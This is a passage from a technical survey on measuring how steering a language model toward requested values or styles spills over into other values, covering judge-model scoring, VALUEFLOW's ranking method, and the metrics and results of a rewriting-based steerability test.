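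In a test on two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, the circle was a poor predictor of which values steering would change. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, asked GPT-4o to use Schwartz's theory to draw a diagram of which values should affect which others. They then steered the models with role prompts or by amplifying single internal features. When role prompts changed a value in Gemma, the values that the diagram marked as affected changed 51% of the time, while those it marked as unaffected changed 60% of the time. The diagram did no better in the other three combinations of model and method. Diagrams built from each model's own earlier answers predicted the changes better. In the same Gemma test, the values they marked as affected changed 69% of the time, and those they marked as unaffected changed 56% of the time.

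These figures count any change, whatever its size or direction, and the human diagram was GPT-4o's interpretation of the theory. They still show why predictability is a poor standard for deciding which changes to allow. If a model always becomes less accurate when asked for fairness, an evaluator can predict the loss from its past answers, but that doesn't make the loss acceptable.

The steering method also affects spillover. Abootorabi and colleagues compared methods that calculate a steering direction from differences in activations with methods that tune a direction until it produces the desired answers. Both raised the requested value about equally well. But on the main model they tested, similarities between the calculated directions correlated with the circle at 0.27 to 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for the tuned ones. Steering with the calculated directions also tended to raise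 neighbouring values and lower opposite ones, while the tuned directions had less predictable effects. Abootorabi and colleagues count this pattern as a success, which it is if the aim is to imitate human psychology. But a user who asks for more independence may not want the model to argue against every rule.

### Subtracting the expected change

The evaluator can use human data to divide an off-target change into an expected part and an excess. Suppose that people who score one point higher on A in a survey score, on average, 0.5 points higher on B. In the first row of the invented table, steering raised A by 2.0 points, so the expected rise in B is 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 points. The actual rise was 1.2 points, so the excess is 0.2.

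The 0.5 is the slope of a regression line, which equals the correlation between A and B times the standard deviation of B divided by that of A. If A and B have the same standard deviation, the slope is the same in both directions. Steering toward B raised B by 1.8, so the expected rise in A is then 0.9, which matches the observed rise. Steering toward A lowered C by 0.4. If A and C are unrelated in people, that whole fall is excess. It is twice the excess in B, although B moved three times as far.

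The human slope has a margin of error. If the true value could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the excess in B could be from 0 to 0.4, and the evaluator can't be confident that there is an excess at all. The human and model scores also have to be comparable. A slope from a six-point questionnaire may not apply to a judge model's scores from 0 to 10, because the judge may use more of its scale for one value than for another. Scoring people's written answers with the same judge would avoid this problem.

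Another mismatch arises because researchers who study Schwartz's values often subtract each person's average score across all the values, to measure priorities rather than general enthusiasm. Applying the same adjustment to the first row of the table subtracts 0.93 from each change, so the fall in C goes from 0.4 to 1.33. The 0.4 measures how much less the model expresses C, while the 1.33 measures how far C fell relative to the average change. A slope from adjusted human scores should be applied only to model scores adjusted in the same way.

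The method can test whether social justice and future ethics overlap, as Pan and colleagues suggested. Their social-justice persona raised future ethics by 0.32 points for each point of social justice. If the overlap explains this, people's concern for future generations should rise by at least roughly 0.32 points for each point of concern for social justice. Any change in accuracy should count as spillover, even if a survey found that people who care about social justice know less about nuclear power.

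### Why a correlation across people may not apply to one user

A serious objection to using human slopes at all is that a correlation across people describes how one person differs from another. It doesn't follow that when one person wants more of A, they also want more of B. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, point out that most of the evidence for the circle comes from comparisons between people, and argue that treating the between-person structure as the only one is a simplification.

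Even a fairly strong correlation leaves many exceptions. If the correlation between A and B is 0.5 and both follow a normal distribution, about 28% of people who are one standard deviation above average on A are below average on B. For these people, raising B along with A makes the model's answer less faithful. Similarly, openness and conservation are opposed, but with a correlation of −0.67, about 18% of people who are one standard deviation above average on openness are also above average on conservation. They may want to travel the world and still keep their family's religious traditions. *Value incoherence precedes value change* notes that an individual's personality often contains such conflicts.

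One argument for human slopes is that the circle is more than a pattern in survey averages. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel a conflict between pursuing openness and pursuing conservation. If so, some trade-offs will also occur within one person's choices, and repeated measurements could show how strong they are. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues recorded the values behind 13,873 acts by 374 people, an average of 37 each, in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states in real-time behaviors*. Such data are a better basis for judging one user's answers than a survey that questions each person once, although they describe what people did rather than what they want from a chatbot.

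How much B may change when a model is steered toward A depends on the purpose of steering. If a researcher wants to simulate a population, the human correlation is the target, and linking the two values too weakly is as wrong as linking them too strongly. If the model is serving one user who asked only for A, the human slope is at most an upper limit on the change in B. A model that raises A and leaves B alone has done what the user asked, even if the survey predicts that B would rise by a full point.

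Measuring the user's other values is better still. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, surveyed 959 people in the US and scored each person on 19 values, relative to that person's own average. For each question, they multiplied the person's score for each value by the value's relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1) and steered toward the two values with the highest results. They treated movement toward neighbouring values as a benefit, because using more than two steering directions at once tended to weaken each one.

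A user's own profile can also show when steering moves a neighboring value the wrong way. Suppose a user scores +1.2 on universalism and −0.3 on benevolence, and both are relevant to a question. The method would steer toward universalism, and its prompt would tell the model to give benevolence less priority. But benevolence is next to universalism on the circle, so the steering may raise it anyway. The rise would be acceptable if judged by a population slope, but it is an error when judged by the user's profile. For the same reason, explicit requests should take priority over the circle, although models don't always follow them. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) found that conformity can fall even when a prompt asks for more of it alongside strong universalism.

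### Scoring a model steered to several profiles

When each user has a profile with several weighted values, the evaluator also needs to know whether steering to one profile serves it better than steering to another. Sorensen and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. Let f be a profile's scoring rule, such as 0.8 times the score for social justice plus 0.2 times the score for cost, and let M_f be the model steered to that profile. The model is steerable to a set of profiles if, for every f and every other profile f′ in the set,

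f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′)

A model steered to a profile must score at least as well on that profile as the same model steered to any other profile. The summed score for their trade-off steerable benchmarks adds up f(M_f), the steered model's score on its own profile, over all profiles. They mention hypervolume as a related measure.

Both measures can give credit to a model whose answers don't change with steering. Suppose one profile gives social justice a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 0.2, and another reverses these weights. One model gives the same balanced answers for both profiles, scoring 0.65 on each value. A second model scores 0.7 on social justice and 0.3 on cost when steered to the first profile, and the reverse when steered to the second.

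| Model | Score on each profile when steered to it | Score on each profile when steered to the other | Summed score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores steering | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Responds to steering | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.24 |

The model that ignores steering meets the condition because the two scores being compared are both 0.65. It also has the higher summed score, which makes some sense, since users with either profile get slightly better answers from it by their own standards. But the summed score combines the general quality of the answers with how the model responds to steering, so it can't show whether a model is steerable. Changing "at least as well" to "better" would exclude the model that ignores steering, but a model with a gap of 0.001 would still pass.

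The evaluator should therefore report the gap between profiles separately, with its margin of error. This gap is the model's score on a profile when steered to that profile, minus its score on the same profile when steered to another. With more than two profiles, the smallest gap matters as well as the average, because a model may distinguish social justice from cost perfectly but give identical answers for two similar profiles.

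The gap can't replace the scores, because damage that affects every steered version equally cancels out. If steering lowered all the second model's scores by 0.1, its summed score would fall from 1.24 to 1.04, but the gap would still be 0.24. An evaluator can detect this loss by scoring the unsteered model on the same profiles. Values with no weight in any profile, such as accuracy here, still need their own columns in the table of requested and measured values.

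## Scoring how strongly an answer expresses a value

To fill in the table of requested and measured values, an evaluator must score how strongly each answer expresses each value. The scorer can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, a reward model, a judge model (a language model that scores or compares the tested model's answers) or a person. All of these make mistakes, and some mistakes look like spillover. If a scorer is sensitive to tone or length, and steering changes the tone or length, the scores will change even for values that the answers express as strongly as before.

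### From word lists to human raters

Counting the words linked to each value takes the least computation of any scoring method and always gives the same result for the same text. According to *MoVa* (2025), the original Moral Foundations Dictionary has about 32 expert-chosen words for each moral foundation, and a later list has 3,270 words, based on how more than 500 people labelled news articles. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that these dictionaries have poor precision, so many of the texts they flag don't express the value. For example, a model steered toward social justice may write about "harm" to poor communities, and a list for care will count the word even if the argument is about who should pay.

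Trained classifiers can use context, but someone has to label examples of every value first. *Beyond Human Judgment* also warns that these classifiers generalise poorly to texts unlike their training data. Steering an answer towards an activist's voice, for example, may move it further from that data, and the classifier's extra errors then look like a change in values. Reward models have the same weakness, and their scores can also rise with the length of the answer.

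A judge model needs no training and can rate any value that the evaluator can describe. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 judge models on 2,377 student essays and found two problems that also apply to scoring values. The first is that judges differ in harshness. Their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), yet the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. This difference mostly cancels out if one judge scores both the steered and the unsteered answers. The second problem is the halo effect, where a good overall impression raises every sub-score, and it doesn't cancel out. If steering makes answers more eloquent, all the values may seem to rise together. Scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate calls as its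 main method. With 12 values, this takes 12 times as many calls.

Ratings can also be too coarse. When Pan and colleagues rated climate answers from 0 to 10, steering strength explained less than 3% of the variation in scores. They switched to pairwise comparisons, in which a judge reads a steered and an unsteered answer and says which emphasizes a value more, or calls a tie. On the same data, the comparisons showed win rates of 55–65%. At about $0.10 per 1,000 calls, the 86,400 judgments in their main experiment would cost about $9.

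Pairwise judges are also sensitive to irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the losing answer from each pair and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. The judges were older open models assessing general quality rather than values, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges. In a spillover test, though, a persona that makes answers more assertive could win on social justice, accuracy and cost all at once. Separate scoring may be less sensitive to tone partly because its scale is coarse and misses small changes in both tone and emphasis.

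Human raters cost far more than LLM judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that repeating its consistency checks with human experts would cost about $81,981 and take about 100 days. People also confuse neighbouring values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two annotators independently read 1,000 Russian texts, chose the main value in each from Schwartz's list of ten, and agreed on 62.4% of the texts. If raters often mistake benevolence for universalism, steering toward benevolence will appear to raise universalism as well. An evaluator can estimate this effect by checking how often raters mix up the two values in unsteered texts.

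### How VALUEFLOW ranks an answer

VALUEFLOW, the framework by Kim and colleagues, uses comparisons to produce a score. It relies on a database of reference texts scored for 32 values: 12 from Schwartz's theory, six moral foundations, seven duties and seven kinds of rights. Kim and colleagues collected up to 10,000 texts for each value. Judge models compared each text with randomly chosen others, 30 times per text, and picked the one that supported the value more strongly. A statistical model turned these choices into scores from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it). Seven models then checked whether each score was plausible. If two or more judged it implausible, people rated the text, and the final score was halfway between their average and the original. On the benevolence scale, not helping an old lady up scores −7.5, while rescuing people from concentration camps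 scores 8.5.

The evaluator then scores a new answer in five steps:

1. Pick five reference texts for the value, one from each fifth of the scale.
2. Ask a judge model to rank the answer and the five texts from most supportive to most opposing.
3. Repeat this with new reference texts until there are three rankings.
4. Keep the reference texts' scores fixed and find the intensity for the answer that makes the three rankings most probable.
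5. Convert the result to the value's scale from −10 to 10, and keep it within the range of the reference texts used. An answer that came last every time gets a score just below the lowest of them.

Step 4 uses the Plackett–Luce model. As *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) explains, it treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the top item from the whole set, then the next from those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the probability of choosing a text with intensity θ is e^θ divided by the sum of e^θ over all the texts still available. For a ranking of k texts with intensities θ₁ to θₖ, in order from first to last, the probability is

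P = ∏ⱼ e^(θⱼ) / (e^(θⱼ) + e^(θⱼ₊₁) + … + e^(θₖ))

Suppose a judge ranks reference text A first, the new answer second and reference text B last. A has intensity 1 and B has −1. If the answer has intensity 0, the probability of choosing A first is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.665, and the probability of then choosing the answer over B is e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.731. The whole ranking has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. If the answer's intensity were 1 or −1, that probability would be 0.41 or 0.39 respectively. The best estimate of the answer's intensity is the value that makes the ranking most probable, which is about 0.06.

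The real reference texts are usually several points apart. Under the formula, a gap of 4 points means odds of about 55 to 1 against ranking two texts in the wrong order, so the score depends mainly on which reference texts the answer falls between. A small change in the answer may not change its place in the ranking. Kim and colleagues found that three rankings of six texts gave scores within 1 point of those from a much larger set of comparisons. A half-point change in one answer's score therefore means little, though an average over hundreds of answers can reveal changes of that size.

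The method needs three calls for each value in each answer. Testing 12 values on 100 questions, with one unsteered and 12 steered versions of the model, takes 13 × 100 × 12 × 3 = 46,800 calls.

### Ranking compared with direct rating

Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value, using several judge models. The human labels came from ValueNet, an existing dataset.

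| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance between judges | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Mean gap between highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign flips between judges | 48% | 29% |
| Mean change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking reduced the variance between judges by five-sixths, but their agreement with people on whether a text supports or opposes the value rose by only 4.3 percentage points. So judges can agree with each other much more without being much more accurate. Even with ranking, judges disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value for 29% of texts.

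Part of the improvement may come from putting every judge on a common scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing papers beat rating them only because of where the scores fell on the scale, not because it ordered the papers better. That can't fully explain VALUEFLOW's results, because ranking also improved the order there. The fixed reference texts still seem worthwhile, because in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, comparisons without fixed anchors kept nearly the same order but gave less accurate absolute scores.

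Kim and colleagues also recruited 25 human evaluators, who gave 2,000 ratings and 1,500 comparisons or rankings. VALUEFLOW's scores differed from the human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for four models that rated the texts directly. Compared with each of these models in turn, VALUEFLOW was closer to the human rating 60–79% of the time. When people chose which of two texts better expressed a value, they agreed with VALUEFLOW 85.3% of the time. The average gap between VALUEFLOW's scores for the two texts was 6.44 points when they agreed and 2.80 when they disagreed, so most of the disagreements were probably close calls. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its table and conclusion fit this reading.) When people sorted texts into six levels of intensity, VALUEFLOW's level matched theirs 60.8% of the time and was within one level 86.7% of the time.

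This is good evidence for the scores of the reference texts but weaker evidence for the scores of steered answers, because the reference texts are mostly short statements, while a steered answer may be a paragraph that weighs several considerations.

### One point of benevolence is not one point of security

VALUEFLOW fits its statistical model separately for each value and uses that value's most extreme texts to set the ends of its scale. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that the scores measure intensity within one value and aren't comparable across values.

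This is a serious problem for any measure that subtracts spillover from the target effect. Suppose steering toward benevolence raises benevolence by 3 points and security by 2, for a net effect of 1. If the database had lacked its most extreme security text, and the next most extreme was only half as far from the average, all the other security scores would roughly double. The same answers would then show a 4-point rise in security and a net effect of −1, so spillover would appear to exceed the target effect even though the model had not changed.

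Even the ranking of a model's values can depend on how they are measured. *STONIC* (2026) measured the ten Schwartz values through four interfaces, and conformity ranked ninth on one and first on another.

Scores for the same value can still be compared. If a prompt raises the security score by 2 points and activation steering raises it by 0.5, the prompt has the larger effect on security, whatever a point means. To compare different values, the evaluator has to convert the scores to a common scale.

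One way to compare changes in different values is to divide each change by the standard deviation of that value's scores. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for benevolence and 0.5 for security, a 3-point rise in benevolence is 2 standard deviations and a 2-point rise in security is 4. Doubling every security score would double both the change and the standard deviation, so the result would stay the same. The standard deviation should come from answers that people wrote to the same questions. If it comes from the unsteered model's answers, and their security scores barely vary, even a trivial change will look large.

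The evaluator can also compare each off-target change with the effect of requesting that value directly. In the invented table from the previous section, steering toward A raised B by 1.2 points, while steering toward B raised it by 1.8. Steering toward A therefore had 67% as much effect on B as requesting B directly. This ratio is easy to interpret, but it is unreliable for values that barely respond to direct requests, as Kim and colleagues found with conformity.

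Win rates, which Pan and colleagues use, put every value on a scale where 50% means no change. But a win rate measures how consistently the steered answer wins, not by how much. If changes follow a normal distribution, an average rise of 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a win rate of 84%, and so does an average rise of 2 points with a standard deviation of 2. Ties, when each counts as half a win, also pull the win rate towards 50%. If a judge calls a tie in 80% of comparisons about security, the win rate has to be between 40% and 60%, so spillover into security will look small even if every clear verdict goes the same way. Alongside win rates, evaluators should report standardised changes and the share of ties for each value.

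### Checking the judge

The evaluator should hide which answer is steered by removing giveaways such as "As an environmental advocate", and should show the judge each pair in both orders, counting it as a tie if the verdict changes. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that position bias comes mostly from nearly tied pairs and does little harm to an overall ranking. This is less reassuring for spillover, because a small off-target change produces a nearly tied pair. The wording of the question also affects the verdict. When Pan and colleagues asked a judge to compare two steering methods on the same 50 items, one method's share of wins was 40%, 48% or 66%, depending on which of three wordings they used. An evaluator should therefore choose the wording before seeing any results and then test at least one alternative.

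A second judge should come from a different model family than both the first judge and the model being tested. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites evidence that judges favour their own answers and those of related models. VALUEFLOW's default judge, Gemma-3-27B, was also one of the ten models tested, and it was among the most steerable. Kim and colleagues had good reason to choose it, because it showed the least position bias, but a second judge would help rule out favouritism. The two judges should agree on the direction of each important off-target change as well as on the averages, where agreement was easier to reach in the climate study. If they disagree, people should score a sample. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays scored by people were enough to correct most of the error that calibration can remove.

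The same version of the judge has to score every answer. In Sunkavalli's tests, switching to another version of a judge shifted essay scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If an evaluator scores the unsteered answers in June and the steered ones in September, after the judge has been updated, the shift in scores could look like spillover into every value.

The noise check from the previous section, running the unsteered model twice, also works here if the judge scores one set of answers as if they came from the steered model. The model has to sample its answers at random, because if it always picks the most probable next word, it will write nearly the same answer twice. With 200 questions and ties in half the comparisons, the win rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points from chance alone, so an off-target win rate of 53% is no evidence of spillover. Asking the judge the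 same question repeatedly can't replace this test, because it shows only how consistent the judge is. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate.

Answer length needs a separate control. For every value, Pan and colleagues found a correlation below 0.28 between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. The ranking of the steering methods didn't change when they kept only pairs of answers whose lengths were within 20% of each other. Filtering by length can also remove real effects, since an answer that adds a discussion of fairness will often be longer. Setting the same word limit for steered and unsteered answers partly avoids this problem. Tone is harder to match, but the evaluator can rewrite some unsteered answers to be longer or more assertive without changing what they say about any value. If the judge then finds that the rewritten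 answers express accuracy or social justice more strongly, similar changes in the steered answers may not be spillover.

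## Testing models steered by prompts

An evaluator can avoid the mistakes of judge models by starting with attributes that a formula can calculate. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, does this for requests to rewrite a text. If a user asks a model to make a news story harder to read and says nothing about formality, software can calculate the story's reading difficulty and formality before and after the rewrite. The software gives the same text the same scores every time.

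### Three measures of a rewrite

The method treats each text as a point in a space with one axis per attribute, running from 0 to 1. The source text is at z₀, the result that the user requested is at z*, and the model's output is at ẑ. If the user doesn't mention an attribute, z* keeps the source text's value for it. Let e = z* − ẑ be the gap between the request and the output, and let u be the direction from z₀ to z*, scaled to a length of 1. The three measures are then

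steering error = ‖e‖

miscalibration = |e · u| / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = ‖e − (e · u)u‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Steering error is the straight-line distance between the request and the output. Miscalibration is the part of that gap that lies along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. It shows whether the model went too far or not far enough. Orthogonality is the part of the gap at right angles to that direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved. It is meant to capture side effects. Zero is the best score on all three.

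In this invented example, the user asks only for harder reading.

| Text | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Requested | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The gap is 0.1 in difficulty and 0.2 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The text moved √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.361 in total, and 0.2 of that was at right angles to the request, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.361 = 0.55.

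Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so it doesn't measure size. A rewrite that raised difficulty by 0.03 and formality by 0.02 would also score 0.55, though hardly anyone would notice the difference in formality.

When a user requests several changes at once, orthogonality also no longer measures only spillover. Suppose the user asks for 0.4 more difficulty and 0.4 more formality, and the model raises difficulty by 0.4 but leaves formality unchanged. No unrequested attribute has changed, but orthogonality is 0.71 because the text moved at 45 degrees to the requested direction. An evaluator who wants to measure spillover should report changes in the unrequested attributes separately.

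### The rewriting test

The test uses four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which rises with words per sentence and syllables per word. The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. For each attribute, the range from 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of a pool of 8,303 texts, including news stories, Reddit posts and chapters of novels. For length, this range is 78 to 1,509 words.

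The researchers took 64 texts from the pool and generated 32 goals for each, making 2,048 requests. Each goal changes three attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and leaves the fourth alone. They drew the goals at random so that rare combinations, such as "more formal but shorter", would get as much weight as common ones. In the prompt, they used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5, and told the model not to change anything else, even if the result sounded awkward.

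The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from December 2024, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking each attribute's level at random. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did slightly better at 0.429. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

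Orthogonality barely improved with model size. The best median was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, so its typical rewrite moved about as far at right angles to the request as along it. Each request covered three attributes, so some of the movement at right angles may come from uneven treatment of those three rather than spillover into the fourth.

Requests that mention reading difficulty but not formality give clearer evidence of spillover. When Llama 3.3 70B made texts harder to read, it tended to make them more formal too. This makes it harder to satisfy unusual requests to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions. The model's median steering error was 0.535 on those requests, compared with 0.404 when the user wanted both to move in the same direction. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

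The prompt ruled out all other changes, so the models should not have changed the formality, even though people's harder texts are often more formal too. The models also don't simply copy the correlations in their source texts. When the researchers analyzed rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B, after accounting for the source text and the instruction, many correlations between attributes had changed sign.

### Better prompts, more attempts and training

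Rewording the prompt brought the models closer to the requested amount of change but did little to reduce side effects. With Llama 3.1 8B, *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* compared the standard prompt with versions that added specific editing advice, asked the model to plan its edits first, or dropped the ban on other changes. Adding advice and dropping the ban lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Keeping the ban reduced orthogonality somewhat, but it seems to have done so by making every change smaller, including the requested one. Orthogonality stayed closer to 1 than to 0 under every prompt.

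In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N rewrites and software keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With only four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404 and an orthogonality of 0.673, better than a single attempt by any model in the study. So the small model could already write texts with fewer side effects, but it rarely did so on the first try. Further gains took much more computation, since each doubling of N, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a reliable way to score the rewrites. If a judge model scored them on the values they express, picking the best of 128 would favor answers that the judge had overrated.

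The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, rewarding lower steering error. They simplified the task to two attributes, difficulty and formality, and requested a change in only one, so orthogonality here does measure spillover. The table shows averages over 1,024 requests about texts that the model hadn't seen in training. These averages can't be compared with the four-attribute medians above.

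| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original model, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on steering error cut that error by 60%, but orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's text reports that orthogonality fell to 0.121, but its table gives that figure for best-of-128 sampling.) Almost all of the gain came from the model making the requested change more accurately.

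The original model's average orthogonality of 0.147 is low partly because the model returned the source text unchanged for 135 of the 1,024 requests. An unchanged copy ignores the request, but it has no side effects, so it scores a perfect 0. Without those copies, the original model's average would be about 0.147 × 1,024/889 = 0.169, slightly worse than the 0.160 of the trained model, which never copied the source.

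In one of the paper's examples, the user asked for a "much more informal" version of a news story about a TV talent show judge. The original story had a reading difficulty of 0.703 and a formality of 0.568.

| Version | Reading difficulty | Formality | Steering error | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's copy | 0.703 | 0.568 | 0.564 | 0 |
| Trained model's rewrite | 0.970 | 0.000 | 0.267 | 0.43 |

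The orthogonality scores can be calculated from the coordinates and steering errors in the paper. The trained model made the story informal by filling it with words like "totally", which lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33. The story therefore scored as much harder to read on the readability formula, though many readers would probably disagree. The copy is the better answer if orthogonality is the only measure.

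In the last row of the table, the model was optimized only to reduce side effects. Its orthogonality score fell to 0.025, but its miscalibration rose to 1.463. Leaving the text unchanged gives a miscalibration of 1, so the model did worse on the requested attribute than if it had done nothing. A low spillover score is therefore only meaningful alongside the effect on the requested attribute.

The paper also claims that training made the model better at controlling the two attributes independently. Before training, average orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.216 for requests to move both attributes in the same direction and 0.330 for requests to move them in opposite directions. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap almost disappeared, but mainly because the model got worse at same-direction requests, which had been easier for it.

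Some individual rewrites do show better control. When asked to make a text more formal but easier to read, the original model used longer words and kept the sentences long, so its version became harder to read. The trained model also used longer words but avoided this side effect by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5.

### What style can't tell us about values

All four attributes in the rewriting test are stylistic, so a model could delete every mention of a policy's harms without changing any of the four scores. A model that can separate formality from difficulty may still confuse fairness with accuracy.

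The formulas would work for values, but only if the scores were standardized. Steering error combines the gaps on all the axes into one distance, so a value scored on a larger scale would dominate the result.

A model may also follow a broad instruction but not a detailed one. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested control over language features, sentiment and personality at three levels of detail, from what the model should express to the exact wording it should use. Control often weakened as the instructions became more specific.

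The age of the tested models also matters, since newer models may follow such requests much better. Even recent research often uses older models. For example, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) broadly compares steering methods, but it covers only two sizes of Gemma 2, a model from 2024. The rewriting test would be easy to repeat on current models because its main scores need no judge.

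### Steering toward one value

Kim and colleagues used prompts to steer ten models toward each of 32 values, and scored the answers with VALUEFLOW's ranking method. Nearly all the models came out in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test has 500 questions, 100 from each of five datasets. One question is whether to donate a large sum to charity if it means giving up a luxury.

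One type of prompt tells the model to answer as a person who strongly values (+2), slightly values (+1), slightly rejects (−1) or strongly rejects (−2) something, such as the welfare of people close to them. A second type gives three short statements that the user has made or agreed with, and the model has to infer the user's values from them.

Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved furthest in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved least, especially when prompted to reject a value. Prompts with user statements produced the same ordering of models but less extreme answers.

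Two models can have similarly small target effects for different reasons. When told to reject the welfare of people close to it, Claude 4 Sonnet declined to play the role. Phi-4 answered, but suggested splitting the money between the charity and the luxury. Across the test, refusals were most common at −2. On benevolence and universalism, Claude 4 Sonnet refused unusually often, while Phi-4 had one of the lowest refusal rates. Evaluators should count refusals separately, because a model that refuses half the time and otherwise complies fully can have the same average as one that always compromises.

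Some values were also harder to move than others. Scores for hedonism and most of the rights rose when the prompt asked for an increase but were hard to lower. Security already scored high without steering, so it had little room to rise. Conformity hardly moved in either direction.

The models may have seemed to resist rejecting conformity partly because of how the request was worded. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues compared prompts that named a value with prompts that named its components. When told to reject conformity, the models still scored an average of 4.7 on it, on the scale from −10 to 10. When told to reject its two components, obeying rules and not upsetting other people, they scored −1.7. For benevolence, the two kinds of prompt gave similar results (−3.3 and −3.7). An evaluator should therefore try more than one description of a value before concluding that a model can't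 be steered away from it.

Models may not apply a requested value selectively. Kim and colleagues used an embedding model, which places texts with related meanings close together, to find the questions most and least related to each value. Steering changed the answers by similar amounts in both groups, because the models often brought the value into questions that had little to do with it. A model that does this would fail a control question, but embedding distance is only a rough guide to relevance, so people would have to check the questions before treating this as a failure.

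The effect of a prompt also fades. Kim and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B an instruction about benevolence at the start of a conversation and then asked 100 questions without repeating it. Over 50 runs, the benevolence scores drifted back toward neutral, slightly faster when the model had been told to reject benevolence. Nobody measured whether changes in other values faded at the same rate. If they faded more slowly, the spillover would eventually exceed the intended effect.

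These single-value tests score only the value in the request, so they can't show spillover. Collecting the missing scores for one model at one strength would mean scoring 500 answers for each of the 32 requested values on the other 31. At three judge calls per score, that would take 32 × 500 × 31 × 3 = 1,488,000 calls. A sample of 50 questions would take about 149,000 and could still reveal large effects.

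### Steering toward two or five values

The tests that combine several values in one prompt do score every value involved. In prompts with two values, Kim and colleagues asked for both strongly, for one more strongly than the other, or for a strong rejection of both. When the values were similar, such as benevolence and universalism, the effects roughly added up, and the score rose more for the value requested more strongly.

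Opposed values interfered with each other. When the prompt told models to reject both conformity and hedonism, one score fell sharply while the other fell less or rose slightly. Someone can reject both values, as a hermit might who cares about neither social rules nor pleasure. But prompting a model to reject one value seems to push it toward the opposite value.

To steer five values at once, the researchers requested one at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2, and rotated which value got which strength. The value at +2 largely determined the result. Values the model was told to reject mostly became weaker without turning negative. With universalism at +2 and benevolence at −2, for example, benevolence ended up near neutral, probably because the two values are closely related.

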